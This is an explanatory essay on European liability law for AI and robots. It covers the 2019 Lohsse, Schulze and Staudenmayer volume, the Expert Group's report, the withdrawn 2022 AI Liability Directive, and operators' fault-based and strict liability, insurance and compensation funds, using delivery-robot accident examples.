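# Fault, strict liability and AI personhood in the 2019 volume co-edited by Sebastian Lohsse

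## The volume, its authors and the law they started from

Liability law decides who has to pay when someone suffers harm. Its traditional rules require wrongdoing by a person or a defect in a product. These rules fit artificial intelligence (AI) less well, because a system that keeps learning after its sale can do things that nobody predicted. In the Internet of Things, where everyday objects exchange data over a network, many firms may supply the hardware, software and data for one device, and a victim may never find out which of them caused the accident. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) collected a group of European lawyers' answers to these problems in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*.

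The papers come from a colloquium at the University of Münster in Germany on 12 and 13 April 2018, the fourth in a series on European Union (EU) law and the digital economy. Sebastian Lohsse and Reiner Schulze were law professors at Münster. Dirk Staudenmayer was an honorary professor there and headed the contract law unit in the justice department of the European Commission, the body that proposes EU legislation. A note to the editors' introduction says that the text expresses only their personal opinion and does not bind the Commission. According to the programme, the University of Münster's *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), Staudenmayer opened with a talk on the discussions at EU level and moderated the closing panel. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the member of the European Parliament who had led its work on robots, was due to sit on that panel, and Lohsse was due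 to give the concluding remarks.

Much of the volume concerns manufacturers, but several of its ten chapters deal with others who might have to pay. "Robot Liability", by Gerhard Wagner of Humboldt University in Berlin, covers manufacturers, users and the idea that a robot might itself owe damages. Bernhard Koch of Innsbruck and Ernst Karner of Vienna asked how far existing law reaches, and Gerald Spindler of Göttingen wrote about user liability and strict liability. Herbert Zech, then at Basel, wrote about the specific risks of autonomous systems. Georg Borges, who was not on the programme, added a chapter on insurance and compensation funds. Lohsse signed only the preface and the introduction, both jointly with his co-editors, so the arguments in the chapters are not his.

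### A delivery robot and three kinds of liability

Suppose a courier company's delivery robot knocks over a passer-by on the pavement and breaks her wrist. She might claim compensation in three ways.

Fault-based liability lets the passer-by claim from anyone who harmed her intentionally or by failing to take due care. If the courier company skipped the robot's maintenance or ignored a warning that its sensors were failing, she has a case, though she usually has to prove the carelessness herself. If an employee was careless, the company may be liable for the harm that employee caused (vicarious liability). Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes fault as the most important pillar of liability outside contract in most European jurisdictions. Wendehorst explains that the law needs a reason to move a loss from the person who suffered it to somebody else, and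 the other person's fault is that reason. A courier company that took all due care therefore owes the passer-by nothing on this basis.

She can bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, the law in force when the contributors wrote, she must prove her injury, a defect in the robot, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect must also have existed when the robot left the manufacturer, which is an awkward requirement for a machine that changes through updates and learning. The directive also allowed member states to give producers a defence where the science of the day could not have revealed the defect. Wendehorst remarks that this defence brings product liability fairly close to fault-based liability.

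Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm from a risk one is responsible for, whether or not one was careless. The usual examples are liability for aircraft, railways, ships and motor vehicles. If strict liability applied here, the courier company would have to pay because its robot caused the injury, even if the company had been careful and the robot had no defect. The company might still avoid liability if an overwhelming outside event caused the accident. Lawyers often call product liability "strict" as well, because a careful producer can still be liable, but the victim must prove a defect to recover anything from the producer.

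Whether strict liability would help the passer-by depends on where she lives. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission appointed in 2018, surveyed national law. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), its report, records that most jurisdictions have special rules for motor vehicles but none for most other connected technology. Unless her country's law treats the robot like a car, she probably has to rely on fault or on a defect. Both may fail her if the company was careful and nobody can identify a defect because the robot learned the harmful behaviour on the street and its software is too opaque to analyse.

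Existing liability law already applied to robots. Wagner (2022) points out in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* that liability rules are typically neutral about technology, so the same rules apply to horse-drawn coaches and steam engines, and they already bind the makers and users of autonomous systems. The dispute is about whether the results of applying these rules are acceptable.

### Why the EU had rules for producers only

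The EU had harmonised only one of the three kinds of liability, the producer's. The reason is largely historical. According to Lohsse and colleagues, liability rested almost entirely on fault until the industrial revolution. When steam trains threw sparks into fields and forests, legislators responded with statutes that imposed liability regardless of fault. Statutes on cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations followed in the twentieth century. These laws were mainly national, and where states wanted common rules they made international agreements rather than use European law. The editors call the 1985 directive on products "pioneering", but the EU did not follow it with a general law on the liability of people who run dangerous machines.

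The Expert Group lists some exceptions: EU rules on compensation for breaches of data protection and competition law, and a directive that obliges drivers to carry insurance. That directive harmonises the insurance cover but leaves each state to decide who is liable for an accident.

The states have decided this differently. German law makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable, and the legislature deliberately kept that rule when it allowed automated cars on the roads. Malta bases liability on fault for traffic accidents in general, Poland for collisions, and Spain for damage to property. Italy's traffic rules presuppose a driver. Greece and the Netherlands exclude passengers from strict traffic liability, although Dutch insurers have since agreed to pay them. The same accident with a driverless car could therefore lead to full compensation in one country and none in another.

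### What set off the debate

The Commission wrote in 2015 that legal certainty about liability was essential for the Internet of Things, and it opened the discussion proper with a paper on the data economy in January 2017. The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, brought the subject to public attention. Parliament could not propose a law itself, so it asked the Commission to propose a directive on the legal questions that robots and AI were expected to raise in the next ten to fifteen years.

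The members of Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less one can regard them as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. Where a robot takes its own decisions, they wrote, the traditional rules would no longer determine who should pay. They asked the Commission to choose, after an in-depth evaluation, between strict liability and a "risk management" approach. Strict liability would require the victim to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning. The risk management approach would place liability on the person able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences.

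The resolution then lists options for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider":

- compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would take out for certain categories of robot, as owners already do for cars
- a compensation fund, which would pay where no insurance did and might serve other purposes too
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly take out insurance
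- a public register that would link each robot to its fund by an individual number
- in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons", who would themselves have to make good the damage they cause

The last of these became the most famous, and Wendehorst calls it a "much-quoted and much-criticised plea". The text is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Electronic persons are one item on a list of things to study, and another paragraph of the resolution says that, at least at the present stage, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. An annex on what the directive should contain calls for a compulsory insurance scheme and a supplementary fund, and its recommendations on liability do not mention electronic persons. Parliament thus recommended a fairly conventional scheme modelled on motor insurance and left open whether liability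 should be fault-based or strict.

In May 2017 the Commission announced that it would consider whether the law needed adapting, and in October the heads of state and government, meeting as the European Council, invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI. The Commission published its communication on AI, with a staff paper on liability, on 25 April 2018. The colloquium in Münster had ended twelve days earlier, so its speakers were addressing a legislator that had not yet decided what to do.

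### The editors' case for European rules, and their conclusion

Lohsse and colleagues favour acting at European level because data and smart products cross borders, and different national rules would create trade barriers. They thought a worldwide convention would be best in principle but unrealistic while China and the United States were competing for leadership in AI. That left Europe as the workable level "for the time being". They also link liability to the spread of AI, because businesses need to know which risks they run and what to insure, and people will not embrace the technology unless victims can count on fair and fast compensation.

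The argument about trade is stronger for producers than for operators. The editors' example is a smart loudspeaker that topped Amazon's Christmas sales, a product that a manufacturer sells in many countries. A courier company that runs robots in one city causes its accidents there, and national law can deal with them much as it deals with cars. For operators, the case for European rules has to rest more on legal certainty for firms active in several countries and on public trust. The editors seem aware of this. They lean towards strict liability for operators as a supplement to that of producers, but they write that it would take the EU into uncharted territory, and they leave open whether its legislator could remain as reluctant as it had been. The Expert Group also cautions in its survey that, as experience with the 1985 directive showed, harmonising only certain aspects of liability law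 does not always produce uniform outcomes.

The editors begin their introduction by asking whether the digital age needs "completely new answers". They conclude from the discussions at the colloquium that a careful readjustment of traditional concepts will probably be enough. They list fault-based liability, strict liability in certain sectors, product liability, vicarious liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds, but not the electronic person. None of the listed measures would be enough on its own, so they recommend combining them in layers, sector by sector.

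This is a modest conclusion, which the editors qualify with "probably". They are summing up two days of discussion among lawyers, and they do not test their combination against a set of accident cases or estimate what it would cost. They acknowledge that they also leave the hardest part undone, which is deciding which sectors need which layers. They also acknowledge that under a sector-by-sector approach, the law will always lag behind the technology while legislators evaluate each new risk. A general rule would cover new risks at once, but its limits would be unclear. Their example is a general rule that ended up imposing strict liability for every use of AI in a smartphone.

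### The Expert Group

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018, a month before the colloquium. One branch dealt with the Product Liability Directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had the wider task, and "the Expert Group" here means this branch. The Commission asked it whether existing liability schemes suited technologies such as AI, advanced robotics and the Internet of Things, and whether those schemes still encouraged investment and users' trust. The group was to recommend changes where the schemes fell short, and it could go beyond existing national and EU instruments. Its remit was limited to non-contractual liability and excluded technical safety standards.

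The group met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. It worked through use cases that included autonomous cars, smart homes, healthcare applications and drones, and published its report in November 2019. Its general finding, which resembled the editors', was that national law already gives victims at least basic protection but needs certain adjustments. The report did not bind the Commission. Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a trade association's account of a parliamentary committee meeting that January, records that Staudenmayer presented the report to members and stressed that it was not the Commission's official line. The Commission proposed its own rules on fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, only in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

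The Expert Group's report came after the volume and reached similar conclusions, but it is only partly an independent check, because Borges, Karner, Koch and Spindler contributed to the volume and were also among the group's sixteen members. They wrote four of the five chapters in the part on the basis of liability and who should bear it, which contains most of the volume's material on operators, users and insurance. Wagner and Zech were not members of the group. The other twelve members, including Wendehorst, wrote no chapters in the volume, so their agreement does offer it some independent support. But where the report agrees with one of those four chapters, the same person may have made the same argument in both.

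## Fault-based liability of operators and users

Careless users are already liable under fault-based rules in every EU member state, so Wagner's chapter in the volume focuses on how much liability they should bear once machines act on their own.

### Control moves to the manufacturer

Wagner calls anyone who owns, keeps or operates a system after its sale a "user". The user of a conventional machine makes most of the decisions that affect safety. A driver who looks at a phone can cause an accident, for example, and the prospect of paying damages gives drivers a reason to watch the road. With an autonomous system, those decisions depend on software that the manufacturer designs. Since liability can only encourage care in people who are able to take it, Wagner concludes that the user's share of liability should shrink and the manufacturer's should grow.

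In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) use economic analysis to reach a similar but more cautious view. They write that autonomy "tends to" shift control from owners and users to producers, which may justify shifting responsibility too.

In Wagner's account, users stay liable for misuse and for software they add or change, because they have then taken back some control. Wagner (2019) listed users' duties under German law more fully in slides for the German Ethics Council. A user must put the robot into service carefully, which includes long test phases and detailed instructions to any people in need of care who will live with it. The user must also maintain and monitor the robot, and take greater care if it is a medical device.

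That list suggests a limit to the argument about control. Someone who buys a driverless car and rides in it is close to being a passenger and has few chances to be careless. A courier company with two hundred delivery robots does not steer them, but it decides when they go out, on which streets, in what weather, and how many employees monitor them. It can injure people by making these decisions badly. Wagner's conclusion is therefore more convincing for consumers than for companies that run fleets.

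Fault-based liability also adjusts without any reform as users lose control, because a user who makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to be careless. This adjustment leaves victims worse off, since someone who could once have sued a careless driver may now have to prove that a product was defective.

### Unbundling

The argument so far depends on the product being closed, with one manufacturer supplying both the hardware and the software. Wagner expects problems with "unbundling", where firms sell hardware and software separately, or in a form that lets users change the software that governs safety. A courier company might buy a robot from one firm and its navigation software from another, and then alter the settings itself. If the robot injures someone, each of the three can blame the other two, and a victim who relies on fault has to prove which of them was careless.

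Wagner discussed electronic persons as a possible answer to this, but did not think the problem urgent. In *Robot Liability*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Wagner (2018) advised policy makers to concentrate on product liability until unbundling occurs on a significant scale.

Buiten and colleagues are less worried about accidents that many parties could have caused. They point out that cars also contain parts from many suppliers, and that existing liability law handles cars effectively. The comparison holds as long as one manufacturer puts its name on the finished car and is liable for all of it. It is weaker for a robot that the user has assembled from separate products, so the size of the problem depends on how common such robots become.

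### Duties to choose, monitor and maintain

The Expert Group defines the operator as the person who controls the risk of operating a technology and benefits from its operation. It says operators should have to choose the right system for the task and for their own skills, monitor it, and maintain it. It describes these duties as adapted versions of those the law already recognises for older technology. In one of its examples, a retailer keeps delivering by drone during a storm everyone could foresee, and a drone falls on a passer-by. The retailer is at fault because it did not stop the flights.

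In another example, both the operator and the producer have duties. An airline buys a plane whose new autopilot software can, in very exceptional circumstances, cause a crash unless the pilot switches it off. The airline has to learn about this feature and train its pilots, while the manufacturer has to warn the airline and possibly offer the training. The group argues that advanced technology makes it harder for operators to acquire the right skills. It would still have operators bear that risk, but it considers it unfair to leave producers out, so producers should design, describe and market their products so that operators can meet their duties.

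The group also observes that courts in many countries have raised the duty of care so far that fault-based liability is hard to distinguish from strict liability, and that new technology often increases these duties. This partly conflicts with Wagner's prediction, because an operator may control fewer of a robot's movements and still face a higher standard for whatever the operator does control.

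### Machines in place of human helpers

Duties of care do not help a victim when the operator has met all of them. The Expert Group gives the example of a hospital that has met its duties, but whose AI-driven surgical robot malfunctions unforeseeably and harms a patient. If a human employee had made the mistake, the hospital might have been vicariously liable. According to Wagner, German law in 2019 had no rule that attributed a robot's "behaviour" to its user in this way. The relevant provisions of the German Civil Code cover human helpers, the official representatives of an organisation, and animals. Wagner rejects an analogy to animals and mentions the idea of treating the robot as a "digital" helper.

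The Expert Group agrees that an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable to the same extent as it would be for the human. Otherwise a hospital could escape liability by replacing its staff with machines.

Vicarious liability usually requires that the helper did something wrong, and it is not obvious what that means for a machine. The experts reached no final conclusion, but they found it most convincing to measure the machine against a human at first, and against comparable technology on the market once machines outperform humans at preventing harm. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have, that is plainly misconduct. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, a court has to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about an X-ray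 machine.

This proposal carries over the differences between national laws. Buiten and colleagues list employers' liability among the cases where a defendant can escape liability by proving that it selected and managed its employee with appropriate care. The Expert Group writes that the blameless hospital in its example should be liable "in any case". But if the hospital's liability must match the existing rules for employees, a hospital in a country with that defence might owe the patient nothing on this basis.

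### Shifting the burden of proof

As a general rule, the Expert Group would still have victims prove what caused their harm. It would ease the burden of proof in several situations, of which these matter most for claims based on fault:

- **Missing logs.** Producers should equip technology to record its operation where the recordings are typically essential and the cost is proportionate. If there are no logs, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them, the court should presume whatever the logs would have served to prove. An operator who has to pay only because the producer built in no logging could recover the money from the producer.
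- **Breached safety rules.** If someone breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, that person should have to disprove causation, fault or both. Only rules adopted by a lawmaker count, and technical standards that develop in practice do not.
- **Disproportionate difficulty.** Once the victim has proved that the technology caused the harm, the defendant should have to disprove fault if it would be disproportionately difficult and costly for the victim to establish the standard of care and its breach.

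The last of these addresses a problem that arises especially with new technology. If no statute prescribes how to supervise a delivery robot, the victim must first convince the court what a careful company would have done, and then show that the defendant did less. The group wanted a clear rule, although it accepted that courts can often reach similar results through existing procedural devices.

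The experts also considered the reverse of the rule on safety, under which a defendant who complied with safety rules would be presumed not to be at fault, or not to have caused the harm. They rejected it, mainly because technology changes faster than rules and they wanted companies to react to new dangers before a rulemaker could.

In *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues told the Commission that the better the law defines proper conduct, the less fault-based liability needs adjusting, because victims will find fault easier to prove. Koch and Borghetti had both written chapters for the 2019 volume. Koch and colleagues added that any advantage for victims of AI needs a justification, because someone hit by an ordinary car might fairly ask why a person hit by a self-driving one should have an easier claim.

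### What the Commission proposed in 2022

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed on 28 September 2022 as COM(2022) 496, took up part of this programme. The Commission drew on the Expert Group's report and three further studies, one of them by Karner, Koch and Geistfeld.

The Commission had received 233 responses to a public consultation. Consumer organisations, citizens and academic institutions strongly supported easing the burden of proof and introducing strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate and warned against shifting the burden of proof completely. The Commission chose the rebuttable presumption, which it called the least interventionist tool, and left the question of strict liability to a later review. National law would have continued to define fault.

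**Article 3** let a court order the provider or professional user of a high-risk AI system, as defined in the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems, to disclose relevant evidence about it. A victim could apply before suing, but only if she had asked for the evidence and been refused, and had presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

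This presumption was narrower than the Expert Group's rule on logs. It applied only to evidence that the defendant had and withheld despite a court order, so it did not help claimants against a company whose robot had never recorded anything.

**Article 4** dealt with causation. When AI is involved, the path from a person's carelessness to an injury has two links. The carelessness has to influence what the system does (its "output", or its failure to produce one), and the output has to cause the damage. Opaque software makes the first link very hard to prove. The court would have presumed that link if all of these conditions held:

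1. The victim proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The victim proved that the output caused the damage.

The defendant could then rebut the presumption, for example by showing that something else was the cause. Running an AI system outside its permitted area would usually satisfy the second condition if the accident happened there, but failing to file a document with an authority would not. For users of high-risk systems, the proposal named two breaches that would meet the condition of fault: failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, or to suspend its use where appropriate, and feeding it irrelevant input data. The European Commission's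 *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of a careless operator that delivers packages by drone and disregards the instructions for use.

For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The directive did not cover cases where AI only advised a person who then acted, such as a doctor choosing a treatment after reading its suggestion, because the harm can be traced to a human decision in the usual way.

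Private individuals had further protection, since the presumption applied to non-professional users only if they materially interfered with the conditions in which the system operated, or if they were required and able to set those conditions but failed to do so. Someone who bought an AI system and simply switched it on for its intended purpose would not face the presumption, but a private owner who ignored the instructions when choosing where to run a robot could. The distinction fits Wagner's view that users should answer for the control they actually have.

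### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose the manual for a delivery robot tells operators not to run it after dark, because its cameras may miss pedestrians. A courier company sends it out at ten in the evening, and it veers across the pavement and breaks a passer-by's wrist. Nobody can work out from the software why it turned, and it might have done the same at noon. Assume the robot is not a high-risk system.

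| Element of the claim | Ordinary fault-based liability | Expert Group's rules on fault | Article 4 of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company was careless | The victim proves it | The victim proves it, unless logs are missing or proof is disproportionately difficult | The victim proves it |
| The carelessness made the robot veer | The victim proves it | The victim proves it, unless logs are missing or other factors justify easing the burden | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely and proof is excessively difficult |
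| The robot's movement broke her wrist | The victim proves it | The victim proves it, as a rule | The victim proves it |

The manual gives the passer-by good evidence of carelessness under all three. Her claim under ordinary fault-based liability may still fail on the second element, because she has to show that the robot would not have veered in daylight. Article 4 was written for this difficulty and would probably have solved it. The Expert Group's rule on breached safety rules would not, because a manufacturer's manual is not a rule adopted by a lawmaker. She would instead have to rely on missing logs or on the group's more flexible test for causation, whose factors include how likely the technology was to have contributed and how far anyone can trace what happened inside it.

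Now suppose that the company followed the manual and the robot veered at noon. The passer-by cannot recover damages under ordinary fault-based liability, and Article 4 does not help her because it presumes a causal link only after someone has been at fault. Under the Expert Group's approach, she could still argue that the robot was doing a human courier's job and that a courier who barged into a pedestrian would have been careless. She would have to prove what the robot did and that it fell short of that standard, and national rules on employers' liability would decide the rest. The Commission left both this idea and the reversal of the burden of proving fault out of its proposal. The proposal did not address accidents in which no human was careless, which most worried the European Parliament in 2017.

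### The withdrawal and the law that remains

The editors of the 2019 volume published the papers of another Münster colloquium in *Liability for AI* (Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, 2023). The colloquium took place on 17 and 18 November 2022, seven weeks after the Commission's proposal.

The proposal made slow progress. By July 2024 the EU had settled the AI Act, and the Commission sent Parliament and the member states a version of the proposal updated to match it. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the update also increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI systems. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, was concerned that month about overlaps with the new product liability rules, but thought those rules left enough "loopholes" to justify continuing with the proposal.

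The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February 2025 and listed the proposal among its planned withdrawals. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the reason in the annex, "No foreseeable agreement", and the Commission's promise to assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. The annex did not name the states that objected or the provisions they disliked.

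Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Anatomy of a Fall* (May 2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. It says American opposition may have influenced the decision to withdraw the proposal, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The withdrawal was still "anticipated" at the time, and the Commission completed it later that year.

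In December 2026, national law still governs operators' liability for fault, as it did when the contributors met in Münster. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and makes some claims against producers easier to prove, but it does not harmonise liability for an operator's careless use of a robot.

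National courts have some ways to help victims. The Expert Group recalls an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian. The pedestrian did not have to prove negligence, because barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. A court might reason the same way about a robot that runs into a person on an empty pavement. But the inference depends on experience of how such accidents usually happen, and there may be no such experience yet with a machine that learned its behaviour on the street.

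## Strict liability and insurance for operators

If a delivery robot veers and injures a passer-by, strict liability would let the passer-by recover damages from the courier company even if the company took every care. Lohsse and his co-editors leaned towards such a rule for operators. Wagner thought a broad version premature, and the Expert Group recommended the rule for a limited set of machines.

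### The editors' case

Lohsse and colleagues argue that many risks depend on how and how much people use AI, and have little to do with defects. A courier company that doubles its robots' hours exposes more pedestrians to them, even though the robots work as well as before. Lawyers generally accept that the user or operator of an ordinary car should be strictly liable alongside the producer, and the editors think the same should in principle hold for driverless cars. They cite Karner's chapter on German and Austrian law here.

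The editors also find it "highly doubtful" that operators should be excused from paying for harm they could not foresee. They reason that the operator increased the risk by keeping the system running and benefited from doing so. The operator of a self-driving car, for example, may be unable to predict what it will do, because the car relies on outside services for information about the road, the traffic and the weather, and its behaviour changes as it learns.

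The point about use is a stronger reason to single out the operator than the point about benefit. The manufacturer also profits from the machine, but usually only the operator decides how many trips a robot makes and where it goes.

Economists make a similar point about the level of an activity, and Zech (2021) applies it to AI in *Liability for AI: public policy considerations*, published two years after his chapter in the volume. Fault-based liability only gives people a reason to take due care, while strict liability also gives them a reason to consider whether the activity is worth its risk. Suppose a courier company earns €10,000 a year from a robot's night route, and the robot causes injuries that cost €15,000 a year on average, however careful the company is. The company runs the route under fault-based liability, because the victims bear the €15,000, but under strict liability it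 stops or waits for a safer robot.

Zech thinks strict liability is particularly useful for new technology, because courts and legislators know less about the risks than the firms that build and run it. A judge who sets a standard of care has to estimate how much risk is acceptable, whereas strict liability leaves that estimate to the firm. Zech adds that this reasoning does not apply to consumers, who have no special knowledge of the risks.

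### The editors' doubts

Lohsse and colleagues did not think that legislators could simply add AI to the list of dangerous things. Besides the choice between a general rule and rules for each sector, they left these questions open:

- **Kinds of harm.** The rule might cover only death and injury, or also damage to property and financial loss. Legislators would also have to decide whether companies could claim or only individuals.
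- **Defences.** An operator who met every safety standard and installed every update might escape liability. If so, someone has to set the benchmark for a system that develops behaviour nobody foresaw.
- **Thresholds and caps.** A threshold would exclude small claims, and a cap would exclude losses above a fixed amount. Both affect whether insurers can cover the risk.
- **Other parties.** The operator's liability has to fit with that of producers and of the many firms that supply a system with data.

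For victims, the most important question is which defences the operator has. If operators can escape liability by showing care and compliance, the rule is hardly strict any more, and an injured passer-by may go uncompensated, as she could under a fault rule.

The editors also wanted a rule that would not discourage producers from selling smart products or users from buying them. Zech replies that strict liability prohibits nothing and only requires firms to decide whether a technology is worth its risk. Without it, a state that knows too little about a risk might ban the technology. He accepts that vague rules deter people unnecessarily and, citing Spindler's chapter, recommends caps on liability, which make the risk calculable and insurable. Under a cap, though, a badly injured victim has to bear any loss above the limit, or prove fault or a defect to recover it.

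### Why Wagner would keep the rule for cars

Wagner thought it premature to make all users of autonomous systems strictly liable. He expects control to move to the manufacturer, so such a rule would put pressure on people who can do little to prevent accidents.

He would nevertheless keep the strict liability that countries such as Germany already impose on the keepers of cars. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car would claim from the keeper's insurer, as she would after any other road accident, without having to investigate the software. The insurer would then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

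The recourse claim is essential to this arrangement. Suppose better software would cost a manufacturer €100 per car and prevent accidents that cost €300 per car. If insurers can recover their losses from the manufacturer, the manufacturer gains €200 per car by making the improvement. Without recourse, the €300 ends up in keepers' premiums, and the manufacturer saves nothing by spending the €100. Buyers might avoid a model that is expensive to insure, but this gives the manufacturer a weaker and slower incentive than having to pay for each accident.

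Recourse depends on product liability law, so the insurer generally has to prove a defect. It is better placed to do this than a pedestrian because it can afford experts and may see many accidents involving the same model. But if nobody can identify a defect, the loss stays with the insurer and the keepers who pay the premiums.

Zech also regards the German rule mainly as a way to spread losses, not to prevent accidents. He doubts that it would transfer easily to other IT systems, because there may be so many of them. It could also create bad incentives when several connected systems contribute to an accident. If a supplier's faulty data makes a robot swerve and nobody can trace the error, the robot's operator pays and the supplier has no reason to improve its data.

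### Which machines the Expert Group would cover

The Expert Group started from the principle that people exposed to similar dangers should have similar claims. It therefore thought a new machine should fall under strict liability if it can typically cause harm as significant as that caused by machines already covered, not merely because it is new. The significance of the harm depends on how often it may occur and how severe it may be.

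For the time being, the group mainly had in mind machines that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. Delivery and cleaning robots would qualify if they exceed a certain weight and speed and operate where they may endanger others. The group would normally leave out smart home appliances. It also had doubts about stationary surgical and industrial robots, because they endanger only a few people, who typically have other protection, such as contractual claims for patients and workers' compensation for factory staff.

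In one of the group's examples, the sensors of a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory malfunction, and it drives out of the building and hits a passer-by on the street. The rules on motor vehicles may not apply to the robot. The group thinks the passer-by should still be able to claim from the factory without proving that the company or its staff were careless.

The result seems right, but it fits awkwardly with the group's emphasis on where people operate a machine. The operator meant to run this robot on the factory's private premises, among staff covered by their own compensation scheme. A test based on where a machine can go when something fails would make more sense than one based on where its operator intends to keep it.

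The boundary has other problems. No figures define "significant harm", so a company cannot tell from the general test which rule will apply to its robot, and there may be no accident data for a new machine. A list of machines would settle the matter, but then the list, rather than the general test, would decide which rule applies, and somebody would have to keep it up to date. The emphasis on public spaces is also hard to defend in every case, because a faulty smart heater can burn down a house and kill guests who never agreed to the risk. A test based on weight and speed also leaves out software with no body, such as a program that helps to diagnose patients.

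The group's best answer is probably that it was extending existing law rather than designing a regime for AI as a whole. Strict liability in Europe typically covers physical harm to people and property, not purely financial loss. The group began with heavy moving machines because they are the most similar to cars and trains, though this does not help the guest's family.

### Frontend and backend operators

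The experts discussed at length whether strict liability should fall on the owner, user or keeper of a machine or on its producer. In favour of holding the producer liable, they noted that technical failures will probably cause most accidents with autonomous cars, and that the producer can prevent these at the lowest cost. On the other hand, the owner decides when, where and why to use the car. They added that owners would pay for the insurance either way, since a producer would include the cost in the price. This is right about who bears the cost, but it does not answer Wagner's point about incentives, because a producer that pays for accidents still gains by preventing them.

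The Expert Group distinguished two kinds of "operator". The frontend operator primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. If they are different people, strict liability should fall on the one with more control over the risk. Benefit helps identify who counts as an operator, but the group did not use it to choose between the two because it is often very hard to quantify.

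The group's example is a privately owned autonomous car. The owner, who is the frontend operator, decides whether to take it shopping or on a business trip. The manufacturer or another provider supplies navigation from the cloud, updates the maps and software, and decides what maintenance the car needs. If the car hits a cyclist on the way to the shops, the owner will have chosen the trip, but the provider will have shaped almost everything about how the car drove. The group expected the frontend operator to have more control "very often", but here the provider seems the better choice to hold liable. If a company runs its own fleet and also provides these services, it fills both roles, so there is no need to choose between two operators.

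The cyclist may not be able to tell who had more control, since that depends on contracts, servers and updates she has never seen. She could sue the owner and lose because the court finds that the provider had more control. The group therefore wanted legislators to name the liable operator in advance where possible. Cars at the two highest levels of automation can drive without human help, at least under set conditions. For these cars, the law could name the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. The provider would take out the insurance and recover the premiums through its fees.

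Two contributors to the volume later took positions on who should be strictly liable. Borges (2022), in *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, supports strict liability based on causation for operators. He would apply it to producers only where they, rather than the operator, play the central role in controlling the risk. Zech would put strict liability for high-risk systems primarily on producers. Among operators, he would extend it only to those with special expertise, whose main business is running digital systems.

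Neither Borges's nor Zech's proposal would normally make a car's owner pay if the provider controls how the car drives. Both are therefore closer to Wagner's view than the editors' broad reference to "the user or the operator" might suggest. Borges sat on the Expert Group and stays close to its position, while Zech's rule differs more. Zech's rule leaves the courier company's status uncertain, because its main business could be either running robots or delivering parcels.

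### When insurance should be compulsory

Strict liability is of little use to a victim if the operator cannot pay. Lohsse and colleagues thought that strict liability for mobile autonomous systems would probably not survive without adequate insurance, whether voluntary or compulsory. The Expert Group was more hesitant about compulsory insurance, which it considered more suitable when harm is more frequent or severe and operators are less able to compensate victims themselves. For example, a small company with fast, heavy robots might go bankrupt after one bad accident, while a large retailer with a few slow ones might be able to pay every claim from its own funds.

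The group did not want legislators to require insurance automatically whenever they impose strict liability, because insurers may refuse to cover a risk when they have no experience from which to calculate it. If they refuse and the law requires proof of insurance, nobody can use the technology. As partial remedies, the group suggested that legislators cap liability at a regularly adjusted amount or let operators provide some other financial security. Private insurers may be unable to cover losses on the scale of a nuclear accident, so the state may have to share the risk.

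Where insurance is compulsory, the group would give the insurer a recourse claim against the person responsible for the harm. For risks similar to those of road traffic, it would also consider letting victims claim directly from the insurer. This is close to the arrangement Wagner wanted to preserve for cars.

Cars are the easiest case because insurance is already compulsory for them, and the rules on motor vehicles will most likely apply to autonomous ones. No such scheme covers a delivery robot that does not count as a vehicle, and its insurer has to set a premium with little accident history. The group feared that compulsory insurance could keep a technology off the streets in this situation.

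### What compensation funds are for

The Expert Group gave compensation funds a smaller role than the European Parliament had suggested in 2017. It saw no need for new funds to compensate victims of digital technology in general, provided the liability rules worked properly. But where insurance is compulsory, it thought a fund should pay for harm caused by uninsured or unidentified machines, as funds already do for road accidents. Someone injured by a robot that leaves the scene cannot claim from its operator's insurer until she knows whose robot it was.

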